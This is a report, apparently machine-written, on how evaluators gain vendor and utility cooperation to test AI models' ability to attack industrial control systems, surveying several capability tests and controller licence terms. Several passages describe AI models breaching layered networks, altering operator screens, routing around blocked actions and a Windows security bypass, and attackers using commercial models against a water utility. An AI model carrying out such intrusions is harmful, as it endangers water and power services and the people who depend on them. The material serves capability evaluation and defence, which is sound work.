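# Vendor and asset-owner cooperation in testing AI against industrial control systems

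## What a realistic test needs and who holds it

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the breakers of a substation. Since 2025, government institutes, national laboratories and universities have run trials to measure how far AI models can get in attacking these systems. A realistic trial requires industrial controllers, licensed software and records of how a plant is set up, but the evaluator usually owns only some of these. Equipment vendors such as Siemens or Schneider Electric supply the controllers and software, while the records belong to asset owners, the utilities and manufacturers that run the plants. Vendor and asset-owner cooperation covers how evaluators obtain these things and under what conditions.

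Attackers already use AI against industrial control systems. They have it write scripts that read and change the memory of Siemens controllers exposed to the internet, according to a joint advisory from five US agencies, summarised in Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers*. The agencies assessed the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. *AI in the Breach*, by the security firm Dragos, describes an intruder who used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI while breaking into a municipal water and drainage utility in Mexico. One of the models identified an industrial control interface as a valuable target without being told to look for one, but its password guesses failed, according to *(TLP:CLEAR) AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the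 water sector's information-sharing body. Nobody knows what the model would have done with a working password, but a test on realistic equipment could measure it.

### A small waterworks

In an invented waterworks for a small town, a pump lifts treated water into a tower, and the water runs down to the houses by gravity. A level sensor in the tower sends its measurement to a controller, a small industrial computer that is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller's program compares the level with two set points, say 50 and 80 per cent, and starts the pump motor below the lower one and stops it above the upper one. The level changes, the sensor sends a new value, and the cycle starts again. In the terms of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, the sensor, controller and motor form a control loop, and the motor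 is its actuator, the part that acts on the physical process.

People interact with the control system in two places. The operator screen displays the tower level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and lets staff change set points. The engineering workstation is a computer running the vendor's engineering software, which an engineer uses to write the controller's program and load it onto the controller.

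Real sites have somewhat more equipment. *PCaaD* (Green, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) outlines a typical field site, such as a pumping station, with a Windows machine for the operator screen, two controllers for the local process, a third that also communicates with a remote supervisory server, a network switch and a wireless router. Another workstation, off site, handles alarms.

An outsider lacks the plant configuration, which is the site's own record of its network layout, control logic, signal names, set points and alarm limits. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLCBench* that the same pump command can be a named variable on one make of controller and a numbered memory register on another. Someone who reads the register gets a number with no label to show whether it is the tower level or the pump's running hours. Green and colleagues use the term "process comprehension"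 for knowing which parts of a system keep its service running safely, and write that targeted attacks typically require it in detail, down to the particular site's hardware, protocols and control logic.

### What the evaluator has to assemble

A capability test measures what an AI model can do against a defined target, under stated conditions and scoring rules. A test for the waterworks would need the following.

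| What the test needs | In the waterworks | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and firmware (its built-in software) | The pump controller, in the version the works runs | The equipment vendor sells it; the asset owner has the installed unit |
| Engineering software and a licence | The program on the engineering workstation | The equipment vendor |
| Plant configuration | Network drawing, control program, signal names, the 50 and 80 per cent set points, alarm limits | The asset owner, and often the contractor that built the system |
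| A process to control | Tower, pump and water, or a stand-in for them | The asset owner (live plant), a laboratory (model plant) or the evaluator (simulation) |
| An engineer who knows the plant | Someone who can say what the pump would really do | The asset owner, its contractor or a laboratory |
| The AI model, with leave to attack | A model connected to the test network | The AI developer |

Researchers can get much of what this table lists with enough money and patience. Zhou and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and two partner universities, used their own four commercial controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. They loaded the programs with each vendor's engineering software and simulated the physical process. They did not have a utility's configuration, so they wrote control programs for the benchmark instead.

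The engineer's part is easy to underrate, because without checks on the set-up, a faulty test bench looks the same as an incapable model. Before any AI model touched a controller, Zhou and colleagues ran each set-up for an hour with no attacker to confirm that it did not drift into a dangerous state by itself. Then they ran a script, written with full knowledge of the set-up and never shown to the models, to confirm that an attacker could reach the harmful outcome. At the waterworks, somebody would have to know how to overfill the tower before anyone could score an AI model for failing to do it.

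### Why a purchased controller is not yet a plant

A new controller can't control anything until someone writes a program, compiles it, loads it, switches the controller into its running mode and connects it to a process. Zhou and colleagues used hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects a real controller to a simulated process. A server computed how a tank or a heater would behave, wrote the resulting sensor values into the controller ten times a second, and read back the controller's commands to work out the next state.

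The simulated plant matters because a controller can accept a command that has little or no physical effect. A model might write a value to the waterworks controller and receive an acknowledgement, but the value may have nothing to do with the pump, the control program may overwrite it on its next pass, or the pump may start and run only until a high-level cut-out stops it. In Zhou and colleagues' 240 attempts, the controller accepted a write in 141, but the process stayed in the harmful state for the required 30 seconds in only 75. An evaluator with a controller but no simulated plant could have counted the accepted writes but not the harmful outcomes.

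Even so, the 75 depend on choices that the researchers made. One of their four processes, a single tank, resembles the waterworks. The attacker had to hold the level above 85 per cent, while protective logic stepped in at 90. The researchers say that gaps in this logic are specific to their benchmark programs and are not vendor-wide vulnerabilities. At a real waterworks, its own engineers chose the thresholds, and there may be a cut-out on separate wiring that no network message can reach. The same model on the same make of controller might do better or worse there, and it is hard to say which without the plant configuration. Zhou and colleagues also say that they left out damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant, and the response of operators. At the waterworks, an operator might see the alarm and shut off the pump by hand.

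A realistic test also has to account for how an attacker reaches the controller. The models in *PLCBench* began with a network path to it, so the results do not show whether a model could have found one. But when a test includes that path, a model may fail before it reaches the controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at first could not finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned against reading this as weakness in OT, because the model had got stuck in the office-computing part. Mythos Preview later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An evaluator interested specifically in the controls probably has to run the two stages separately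 as well as together.

A model plant comes closer to real conditions. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, built a scaled water treatment works with real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors run by working controllers. It uses air in place of ozone and LEDs in place of ultraviolet disinfection. PNNL says the plant can reproduce an overflowing tank, badly mixed or filtered water, and an operator who has lost track of the plant's condition. The *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* from CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, lists it as one of ten such platforms, five at PNNL and five at Idaho National Laboratory. CISA names "OT capability evaluations" among the uses, though that phrase leaves unclear whether an outside evaluator could bring an AI attacker.

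The PNNL waterworks contains equipment representative of a typical US plant, but it doesn't match the configuration of any particular town's plant. A town's own plant is a poor place to experiment because live systems are "always on", as PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* puts it, and a failed experiment could interrupt the water supply.

### The parties

An equipment vendor could learn from a test how its products fare before criminals do. But it risks having its name linked to a successful attack, even if the product has no new flaw. Zhou and colleagues, for example, claimed no newly discovered vendor vulnerabilities but still named all four makes and models.

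A system integrator, the contractor that designs, programs and installs the control system, often works between the vendor and the plant. At a small plant, the integrator may know the configuration better than the owner. That seems to be why the US agencies behind the Siemens advisory urged organisations to pass it on to their integrators, since, as Help Net Security explains, an owner may not know that its controllers are reachable from the internet. A test could bring an integrator repair work, but it could also expose the integrator's own shortcuts, and taking part could breach a client's confidentiality.

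A realistic test would show an asset owner how its own plant fails, which a generic test cannot do. In exchange, the owner risks an interruption and hands over documents that would greatly help a real attacker. Many owners also have little to spare for testing. OpenEI's *Increasing Robustness and Resilience of Water Delivery Infrastructure* puts the number of US public water systems at about 148,000, many of them small, publicly owned and short of resources. A water system with one engineer cannot easily spare that person for two weeks.

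Security firms such as Dragos sell protection, monitoring or consulting for industrial systems, and through their customers they see more plants than any single owner does. A test gives them findings that attract business, but they would lose much of their business if a customer's details leaked.

The AI developer has the model but generally lacks a plant to test it on. In summer 2025, PNNL ran Anthropic's model Claude against the water treatment platform. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* credits the laboratory with expertise and physical equipment that an AI company would not have had, and concludes that neither side could have done the work alone. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says the laboratory's researchers gained an advanced model and Anthropic gained rigorous testing of its technology to prevent misuse. Testing can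 also hurt a developer, because evidence of strong attack skill may limit what it can sell. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from public release because of the model's attack skill, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* explains.

The evaluator designs, runs and scores the test. It may be a government institute like AISI, a university group, a laboratory or a firm. It stands to gain a measurement that others believe, but they may doubt the result if the equipment is unrealistic or a partner controls the terms of the test. The roles can also overlap, as when PNNL held the model plant, supplied the engineers, ran the trial and paid for it from its own research funds.

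### Capability tests and defensive use

A vendor or utility can truthfully say that it already works with AI models on security when it means defensive use rather than a capability test. In defensive use, an organisation uses a model to find and fix flaws in its own products or systems. AI developers support this through access programmes, which give approved organisations a restricted model. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to selected technology, security and financial companies, to the Linux Foundation and to 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants get a list of flaws to repair and have little interest in the model's failed attempts. In a capability test, failures matter as much as successes because the result is a success rate under stated conditions.

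AISI has both measured models on its simulated networks and had them search its own live systems, where several models found critical flaws that the institute has since fixed. In one arrangement, a security researcher steered the model, approved each action before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but the researcher's help would invalidate a measurement of what the model can do by itself.

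The PNNL work is harder to classify, since it used a model plant and real attack techniques, as a capability test would. PNNL's researchers built a Claude-based agent that reconstructs a known attack from a human-written description, so that defenders can replay the attack after each repair. They estimate that it rebuilt an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours instead of weeks. Anthropic mentions that the researchers had also given the agent ready-made tools, including one for getting past a Windows security feature. Neither organisation's account includes a success rate over repeated attempts. The three-hour estimate is therefore good evidence that the agent saves defenders time, but weak evidence of what Claude could do to a waterworks unaided.

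A vendor that joins an access programme receives a model and doesn't have to lend anyone a controller. But an evaluator planning a capability test needs the controller, the software and preferably someone who knows how a plant uses them, and may have only a share of the findings to offer the vendor in return.

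## What tests so far obtained and what they could not show

How much help an evaluator needs from a vendor or utility depends on what it hopes to claim from the results. Six tests from 2025 and 2026 used materials ranging from a set of files to a laboratory of working controllers. As far as the accounts of these tests show, no equipment vendor lent a device and no asset owner shared its plant configuration. The evaluators bought, built or already had what they used, or designed the test so that they didn't need vendor equipment or plant data.

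### Tests without industrial equipment

In October 2025 Dragos ran a 48-hour "capture the flag" contest, in which more than 1,000 teams searched for hidden answers. Its 34 challenges consisted largely of evidence to analyse, such as Windows event logs, recordings of industrial network traffic and program files. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Alias Robotics entered CAI, an AI agent the company develops. The agent solved 32 challenges, led between the seventh and eighth hours, and finished sixth even though the researchers stopped it after 24 hours. The top three human teams each solved 33.

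The researchers reported that the agent reached 10,000 points 37 per cent faster than the average of the five best human teams, but the fastest human team got there only ten minutes after the agent. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave the agent small hints. The agent also took every hint that the organisers offered. The organisers deducted points for those hints, but the researchers' comparison of the teams leaves out the deductions. The contest is fairly good evidence that an agent with some human help can analyse industrial evidence about as well as strong human teams. It provides no evidence about operating a plant, because recorded network traffic stays the same whatever the agent does.

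Frenos, another security firm, tested whether models could plan an attack once they had the facts. It gave ten models information about a target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal, according to Key4biz's *Come l'AI aiuta a pianificare attacchi cyber a reti elettriche e idriche*. The models had to link these into a sequence of steps, and the researchers checked in a simulation whether the plan would have reached the goal. Of the 16,980 tests Frenos counts, 13,884 were only single decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a full plan and 576 were simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

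Three models succeeded in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of the planning attempts, and three others in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 per cent and the best US one in 5.2 per cent. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) describes only the second group of three as frontier models, whereas Key4biz counts six frontier models. Frenos did not name any of the ten models, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to find out whether a low score came from weak planning or a refusal to plan an attack.

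Frenos also distinguished coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that tries each of ten paths ten times and succeeds once on every path has 100 per cent coverage but 10 per cent consistency. An attacker who can check plans before using them may care mostly about coverage, while someone who gets a single try at a live plant needs consistency.

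At the small-town waterworks, a comparable test would tell the model which register starts the pump, that it can write to that register, and that the aim is to overfill the tower. An outsider would have to discover the first two facts, but the test would not require the model to do so. The simulation would probably not reveal errors in the description either, since both would be based on the same understanding of the plant. Even with the facts supplied, models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have, according to Yeni Şafak.

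Evaluators can test plans more rigorously by running them on equipment. *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026) used four frontier models to plan coordinated attacks on an electricity grid. Its dataset contains 436 attacks over just over 24 hours, recorded on a university's hardware-in-the-loop testbed. A university with such a testbed can run these tests without a utility's help, but the grid is then the university's own design.

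In AISI's Cooling Tower test, the model had to carry out the attack, in seven steps by Help Net Security's count, but the equipment was simulated. AISI's general method needs little from anyone except the AI developer. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that the institute builds its ranges on its own servers, each running many virtual machines with different operating systems and firewalls between them. For OT, he said, the builders might emulate part of a controller's hardware in software. He gave the talk more than a year before AISI published the Cooling Tower results, so his description of the general approach may not match that range in every detail.

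Ghanem also gave reasons why AISI could not simply buy a suitable range. Many existing ranges train human defenders and give the attacker an artificially narrow set of choices. He suggested that the people who could build better ones are busy protecting real systems, which he thought was probably the right use of their time. An evaluator that asks a utility to lend its control engineer is asking for time that would otherwise go to that same work.

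Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish it either, and that no model had at that point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the three completions in ten attempts came later in May, from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. Because the result differs between checkpoints of the same model, anyone who cites it should give the checkpoint or at least the month.

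With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level and if the attempts were independent. The conditions also favoured the model, which started with access to the network, faced no defenders and had no penalty for setting off alarms. However, AISI capped each attempt in its April tests at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and expected better results with a higher limit.

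An evaluator can make mistakes in a simulation with little consequence and start again, which is a good reason to begin with one. But an emulated controller reproduces only the behaviour that its builders knew about and chose to include. If the real product rejects a command in a certain mode and the builders left that out, the evaluator credits the AI model with an attack that would have failed on the real product.

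### Tests on real controllers

The security firm Forescout already had a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code, for one controller made by WAGO. It tested whether AI could adapt the exploit to a similar WAGO model. The researchers started with the old exploit, the second controller's firmware file and one physical unit of that controller. They had no source code, and no debugger on the device to watch its memory as the program ran.

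Claude succeeded with a great deal of steering. The researchers switched to a stronger version of Claude, pointed it to the flawed part of the firmware and redirected it when it got stuck. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. Once its code ran on the controller, though, Claude took only 12 minutes to go from a harmless trial program to two that sent network messages.

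Those messages prove that the attacker's code ran on that controller with that firmware, and they do so more convincingly than an emulator could have. They do not show what effect, if any, the code would have on a pump. The result is also one success on one target, with no success rate. A later attempt to extend the attack permanently disabled the controller, so an evaluator who wants repeated attempts should budget for several identical units.

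WAGO could have made this test easier to interpret by providing debugger access, which Forescout thinks would probably have helped it diagnose the failed attempts. An ordinary attacker is unlikely to have that access, so giving it to the model would change what the test measures. The model could instead work without the debugger while the evaluator's staff used it to find out why attacks failed, which would be a modest request to make of a vendor.

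Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, published a much broader test on real equipment on 6 October 2026. It ran the test in its own OT laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, which its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* lists among the industrial security services the firm sells. The laboratory stood in for a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered network zones of a working plant. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that the equipment came from several manufacturers and that Booz Allen used two leading models but declined to name them.

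The models achieved all eight objectives. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Neither outlet gives the number of attempts behind each objective. The eight successes could have come from eight attempts or eighty, so "eight of eight" is not a success rate and cannot be compared with AISI's three of ten.

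Booz Allen gave the models general instructions and the ranges of network addresses to work in, but no source code or engineering documents. The models still found a surprising amount by themselves. One discovered that a gateway in the supervisory system, the software that operators use to watch and command the plant, had open, logged-in connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller the model had identified. The same model had first altered the wrong copy of an operator screen. When the displays did not change, it searched for the copy in use and altered that instead. An evaluator therefore should not assume that a model needs the plant's documents to make progress.

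Some outcomes require less knowledge of the plant than others. An attacker can see whether a robotic arm moves without knowing what the factory makes. To overfill the waterworks' tower, an attacker would have to know which level matters, which control logic could prevent it and how long the pump has to run. Meeting Booz Allen's objectives, as the press describes them, shows control over equipment but is weaker evidence that a model could ruin a particular process.

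The laboratory's firewalls and separated networks slowed or blocked some actions, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. Even so, the models often found another way. Infocom, citing the study, notes that whether they would do so at a given plant depends on its layout, equipment and engineered safeguards, and on the attacker's initial access. The study describes its results as preliminary.

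According to Infocom, the models had to wait for human approval before exploiting any flaw or causing any physical effect. That rule is sensible around a robotic arm, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Stopping a bad action hides a mistake that an unsupervised model would have made, and approval may signal to the model that it is on the right track. It also matters whether the 16 minutes include time spent waiting for approval. Evaluators who use a similar rule should publish how often people refused and whether the reported time includes the waiting.

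PNNL was the best equipped of the six to support a claim about waterworks, because it had real pumps and tanks and engineers who knew them. Its trial used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic says is no longer one of its frontier models. During one run, a ready-made tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to a different known technique without further instruction. That is a useful sign of adaptability, but it comes from a single episode in an office-computing task.

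The PNNL work was limited mainly by its purpose, which was to have an agent rebuild attacks that the researchers had described, so the researchers had already done much of the planning. On the same plant, an evaluator could give a model only a goal, such as making a tank overflow, and record the result over twenty attempts. A partnership agreement should specify the question to be tested as well as provide access to a realistic plant.

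### Do default passwords make cooperation unnecessary?

An evaluator could conclude from Booz Allen's result that it needs no outside help. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, and a laboratory with enough money can assemble such equipment without a partner.

Testers could reproduce much of a recent attack campaign on US facilities with a purchased controller and a licensed copy of the vendor's configuration software. US agencies have been tracking the group responsible, which they believe is affiliated with Iran. Since at least March 2026, it has reached controllers in water, energy and government facilities. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the group needs no exploit because it installs the vendor's software on rented computers and connects to controllers exposed to the internet.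 It has copied project files from the devices and changed the values that operators see. Help Net Security also reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, though nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

Tests on purchased equipment are often enough to support a warning. If a model takes over a controller under conditions that are common at real sites, it has that skill, and a vendor's agreement would add little. An AI developer could reasonably rely on such a result when deciding whether to restrict the model.

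It is much harder to predict what would happen at an actual plant from tests on bought equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the failed password guesses at the Mexican water utility came from AI-made lists of default and known logins. The evidence is fairly direct, since Dragos examined more than 350 items from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. An evaluator who set up a copy of that interface with its default password could have recorded a success where the real attack failed. One case doesn't show how common good passwords are, and a test bench can't show it either, but asset owners know whether their own plants have them.

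Gaining access is also only part of an attack. Help Net Security reports that between September and November 2025 the security firm Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read controllers' registers at 14,426 internet addresses, while the attempts to write came from a single machine. So few senders may have gone further because they did not understand the industrial process, or because they did not want to cause damage. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues separates these explanations better, because the models' attacks were meant to cause harm, and many of the writes that controllers accepted still did no lasting harm.

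The copied project files show that an attacker can get part of a plant's configuration from the controller itself, without an insider or a stolen drawing. But a new controller doesn't contain a plant's project file. To test whether a model could use one, the evaluator has to load a program that resembles what a real plant runs, and the obvious source is an asset owner or integrator.

Easy tests also stop being informative as models improve. AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon fail to distinguish between the most capable models, and it plans to add monitoring and incident response. If every new model clears all eight objectives against default passwords, the test can't be used to tell which model is more dangerous. A model's failure against bought equipment is also uninformative unless somebody has checked the test bench. Cooperation is therefore most useful to an evaluator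 who wants to reassure people, compare strong models or estimate physical damage, and least useful to one who wants to show that a danger exists.

### Matching the access to the claim

A real device and a real plant configuration support different kinds of claims, and an evaluator may need only one of them. Forescout's claim depended on how a specific controller handles memory, so testing it required the device, and a utility's drawings would have been useless. Testing whether a model can work out which signal keeps a town supplied with water requires the plant's own records. An evaluator could run that test with the waterworks' real configuration and a simulated controller, which avoids the cost of hardware and doesn't involve the live plant. A claim about the physical result at that waterworks requires both the real device and the real configuration.

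The table lists the minimum access needed to support each claim, assuming the evaluator also has the AI model, permission to attack and a way to confirm that the test bench works.

| Claim about the model | Minimum access | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| It can analyse industrial logs, traffic recordings and program files | The files | The Dragos contest |
| It can plan an attack when somebody supplies the facts | A written description of a plant, and a simulation to check the plan | Frenos's study |
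| It can work through several networks to reach a controller | Simulated networks and an emulated controller | Cooling Tower |
| It can run code on a particular controller and firmware version | That device with that firmware, preferably with spares | Forescout's WAGO test |
| It can take control of typical equipment with weak passwords | Real devices, connected as they would be in a plant | Booz Allen's laboratory |
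| It can hold a process in a harmful state through a real controller | The controller, a realistic simulated or model process, and an engineer to check both | *PLCBench* |
| It can tell from a real plant's records which signals matter | A real plant configuration; simulated devices are enough | None of the six |
| It could cause a stated physical outcome at a particular plant | That plant's configuration, matching devices, and details of safeguards outside the network | None of the six |
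| It could do so against that plant's staff and monitoring | All of the above, plus the owner's monitoring tools and operators | None of the six |
| It is unlikely to cause that outcome | The same access, many attempts, and proof that a skilled attacker could succeed on the test bench | None of the six |

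## Buying, borrowing and licensing controllers and their software

An evaluator whose claim depends on a real device needs one, along with its engineering software. It can buy a controller new or second-hand, borrow one from an asset owner or the vendor, or rent time in a laboratory that already has one. The choice affects the price and how much the vendor learns about the test. The software licence may limit what the evaluator can do with the controller and what it can publish. No vendor is known to have enforced such a licence against an AI evaluator, so the evidence on that risk comes from the contracts and from a lawsuit in another part of the security industry.

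### Routes to a controller

| Route | Cost | Delay | Realism | What the supplier learns or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, from a distributor | Full price | Delivery time | A current model, perhaps newer than most plants run | The buyer's identity; the licence terms |
| Second-hand | Usually lower | Finding the right model | Good for older plants, though the unit's history is unknown | The vendor may learn nothing, but can withhold software and firmware |
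| Loan from an asset owner | Little cash, unless the unit breaks | The owner's approval, perhaps the vendor's too | The plant's own model and firmware | The owner knows the plan and can recall the unit |
| Loan or gift from the vendor | Little cash | Negotiation and legal review | Whatever model and firmware the vendor picks | The vendor knows the purpose and can set conditions |
| Time in a laboratory | A fee or a share in the project | Booking, and checks on the AI model | A whole connected system of the laboratory's design | The laboratory sees the attacks and sets the safety rules |

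An evaluator can buy new controllers without anyone's agreement, but it is easy to choose the wrong ones. *Pains, Gains and PLCs* (2017) describes how Green, Le and colleagues spent more than three years building an industrial test laboratory at Lancaster University. They began with one manufacturer's latest products, which limited the network protocols they could study and made it hard to compare old equipment with new. Later they chose devices after talking to companies that run industrial systems. They also mixed makes and ages, because some operators replace everything at once and others replace a unit only when they must. An evaluator building a bench for the waterworks could avoid the same problem by asking two or three utilities what they run before ordering anything.

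A second-hand unit may match an older plant better, but the evaluator may have trouble with the software. The *Software and Cloud Services Agreement* (2026) of Rockwell Automation, a large US controller maker, allows customers to download and use software for a device only if the device came from an authorised source. It gives an unauthorised online reseller as an example of a source that doesn't qualify. Rockwell counts firmware as software, so a buyer of a used controller can't download the firmware version that the waterworks runs, and on a literal reading isn't even allowed to use the version already installed. Rockwell may not be able to enforce the agreement against someone who never accepted it, but an evaluator that also needs Rockwell's engineering software will have accepted it.

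Siemens makes it easier to transfer a licence. Under its *Software Licensing Conditions* (2022), a customer may pass on a licence that has no time limit if it stops using the software and hands over the licence key and certificate. Anyone buying a used Siemens workstation should ask the seller for both. A used controller may also still contain the previous owner's control program, which that owner never agreed to share.

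Borrowing from an asset owner gives the best match, but the licence can also be an obstacle here. Rockwell forbids customers to lend its software, which includes firmware, to third parties, so a utility appears to need Rockwell's consent to lend a Rockwell controller. Siemens defines firmware inside a device as part of the hardware, so its software conditions are less of an obstacle to lending a controller. An owner could instead keep the controller and bring in the evaluator as a consultant. Rockwell permits consultants to use the software, but only for the customer's internal business purposes. A private test of the owner's plant would fit that restriction much better than a public report on an AI model.

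A water utility that lends out its spare controller also risks losing it. Forescout's test permanently disabled the controller it ran on. If an AI model does the same to a borrowed spare, the utility has no spare for restarting the plant quickly after a failure until a new one arrives. A loan from abroad may also fall under export rules.

A vendor can offer things that are hard to buy, such as old firmware, replacements for broken units and access for debugging. It can also choose which controller model the AI attacks and ask for the unit back. None of the AI tests from 2025 and 2026 described so far used equipment lent by a vendor, so they give no evidence of what conditions a vendor would set. A formal partnership agreement would have to settle those conditions.

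Testers who rent laboratory time do not need to own the equipment. Booz Allen offers its Virginia laboratory to clients for validating vulnerabilities and demonstrating attacks, and can connect real devices to emulated ones. Green and colleagues gave outside researchers remote access to the Lancaster equipment through an encrypted connection, and used a small block of network addresses to limit how many could connect at once. Remote access suits an AI model well because the model needs only a network connection, but the laboratory must ensure that the model cannot use that connection to reach anything outside the test.

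An evaluator could also ask to run an AI model on a large temporary plant built for a cyber defence exercise, before the organisers take it apart. For Locked Shields, a NATO exercise, the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, built a power generation system with nearly 70 physical control assets and 100 virtual machines, which sixteen teams defended. Organisers build such plants to train defenders, so they would probably have to change the scoring and the safeguards to test an AI model.

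### How vendors license engineering software

Engineering software usually needs activation, so the vendor supplies either a licence key (a code that unlocks the program) or a dongle (a small device that has to stay connected). Siemens warns that protected software will barely work, or not work at all, without its dongle. The licence also sets how many people or machines may use the program and for how long.

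Licence terms matter more in an AI test than in ordinary engineering, because the evaluator wants to restore the engineering workstation to the same state before every attempt. Virtual machines make this easy, and Green and colleagues ran all their desktop and server applications on them, partly so that they could return to clean copies after an experiment caused damage. But copying a virtual machine also copies the software on it, and Rockwell requires written consent and enough licences before a customer copies a software image. A Siemens "single" licence covers one installation, physical or virtual, while a "floating" licence lets a customer install the software on ten times as many machines as it has paid for, provided that it never uses more than the number paid for at the same time. With three floating licences, an evaluator could prepare 30 workstations and run three attempts in parallel.

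Trial versions are free but come with limits. ABB's *Your Flexible Path to Smarter Engineering* advertises a free 30-day trial of its Automation Builder software and a free Basic edition, for which it mentions no time limit. Under ABB's *Automation Builder 2.3 End User License Agreement*, users of either must let the program send reports to ABB, including which features they use most and how often they start it. Version 2.3 is no longer current, so an evaluator should check whether this still applies before connecting a test bench to the internet. Rockwell also gives 30 days by default, for customers to evaluate software for their potential use. Siemens grants trial licences only for validating its software, and neither purpose easily covers running an AI attack.

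Universities can buy academic licences. Rockwell limits its academic licences to teaching and research at an educational institution and prohibits commercial use. A university studying AI models with its own money is probably within these terms, but one that an AI developer pays to test a product should ask Rockwell first.

Vendors also sell simulators that run on an ordinary computer. *Towards Flexible Security Testing of OT Devices* (2020) lists STEP7 and RSEmulate among the tools for simulating how controllers communicate. These tools have the same limits as emulated controllers. Green and colleagues preferred real devices partly because simulators did not exist for many makes and versions. A simulator would still be useful at the waterworks bench before the hardware arrives, to check that the pump program runs and to write the scripted attack later used to prove that the bench works.

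### What the licences forbid

Rockwell's restriction on measurement reads, "You may not use the Software for benchmarking or other competitive purposes." An evaluator could argue that it is benchmarking the AI model, not the software, and that the word "competitive" shows Rockwell had rival products in mind. This argument is reasonable for a test on one make of controller but weaker for a study that runs the same AI model against several named makes, as Zhou and colleagues did with equipment from vendors other than Rockwell, because readers can use the results to compare the products.

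Other clauses in the same agreement restrict testing more directly. Customers may not bypass a password or other security protection in the software, which includes the firmware. Read literally, this prohibits much of what an attack test is meant to do. Rockwell must also authorise in writing any third-party software that customers connect to the software's automation interface, which lets other programs operate it. An AI agent that controls the engineering workstation through that interface would need permission, even if it only wrote harmless pump programs.

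Under ABB's version 2.3 licence, customers agree to "not disclose comparative test results" to any third party. ABB's older *Automation Builder 1.2 End User License Agreement* restricted "benchmark test results" instead. The newer wording doesn't seem to cover results from testing a single controller, but only the German text counts for interpreting the agreement, so an evaluator should not rely too heavily on the English word "comparative". ABB also forbids customers to emulate the product, which could affect an evaluator that hopes to avoid buying hardware by building an emulated controller from ABB's files.

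Siemens restricts the hardware as well. Under its terms of sale, the customer "shall not reverse engineer, decompile, or reproduce the Supplies or parts thereof", and the supplies include the goods themselves. However, Siemens does not ban benchmarking in its software conditions, where it advises customers to carry out regular vulnerability scanning and testing to help protect their plants. An order may include a further Siemens agreement, which the evaluator would also have to read.

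ODVA, the industry body behind the EtherNet/IP protocol, licenses software for its members' products. Its *Software License Agreement* prohibits the buyer from using the software to provide testing services to any third party. A firm that tests AI models for a fee should look for this kind of clause, since its customer, the AI developer, would be a third party.

Vendors can discover licence breaches by auditing their customers. Rockwell may audit a customer's use of the software itself or send someone else to do it, and the auditor would probably see the test bench. Siemens uses an independent auditor, gives at least two weeks' notice and receives information only about licence breaches. If Rockwell finds a breach and the customer doesn't fix it within 30 days, Rockwell can end the licence, and the customer must then stop using the software, which could stop a test halfway through.

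The simplest remedy is to ask Rockwell for an exception. Its order form overrides its standard agreement where the two conflict, so one sentence in the order could permit security testing by an AI agent and publication of the results. Rockwell would then know about the test, but it would find out eventually anyway if the evaluator publishes the make of the controller.

### What the law allows anyway

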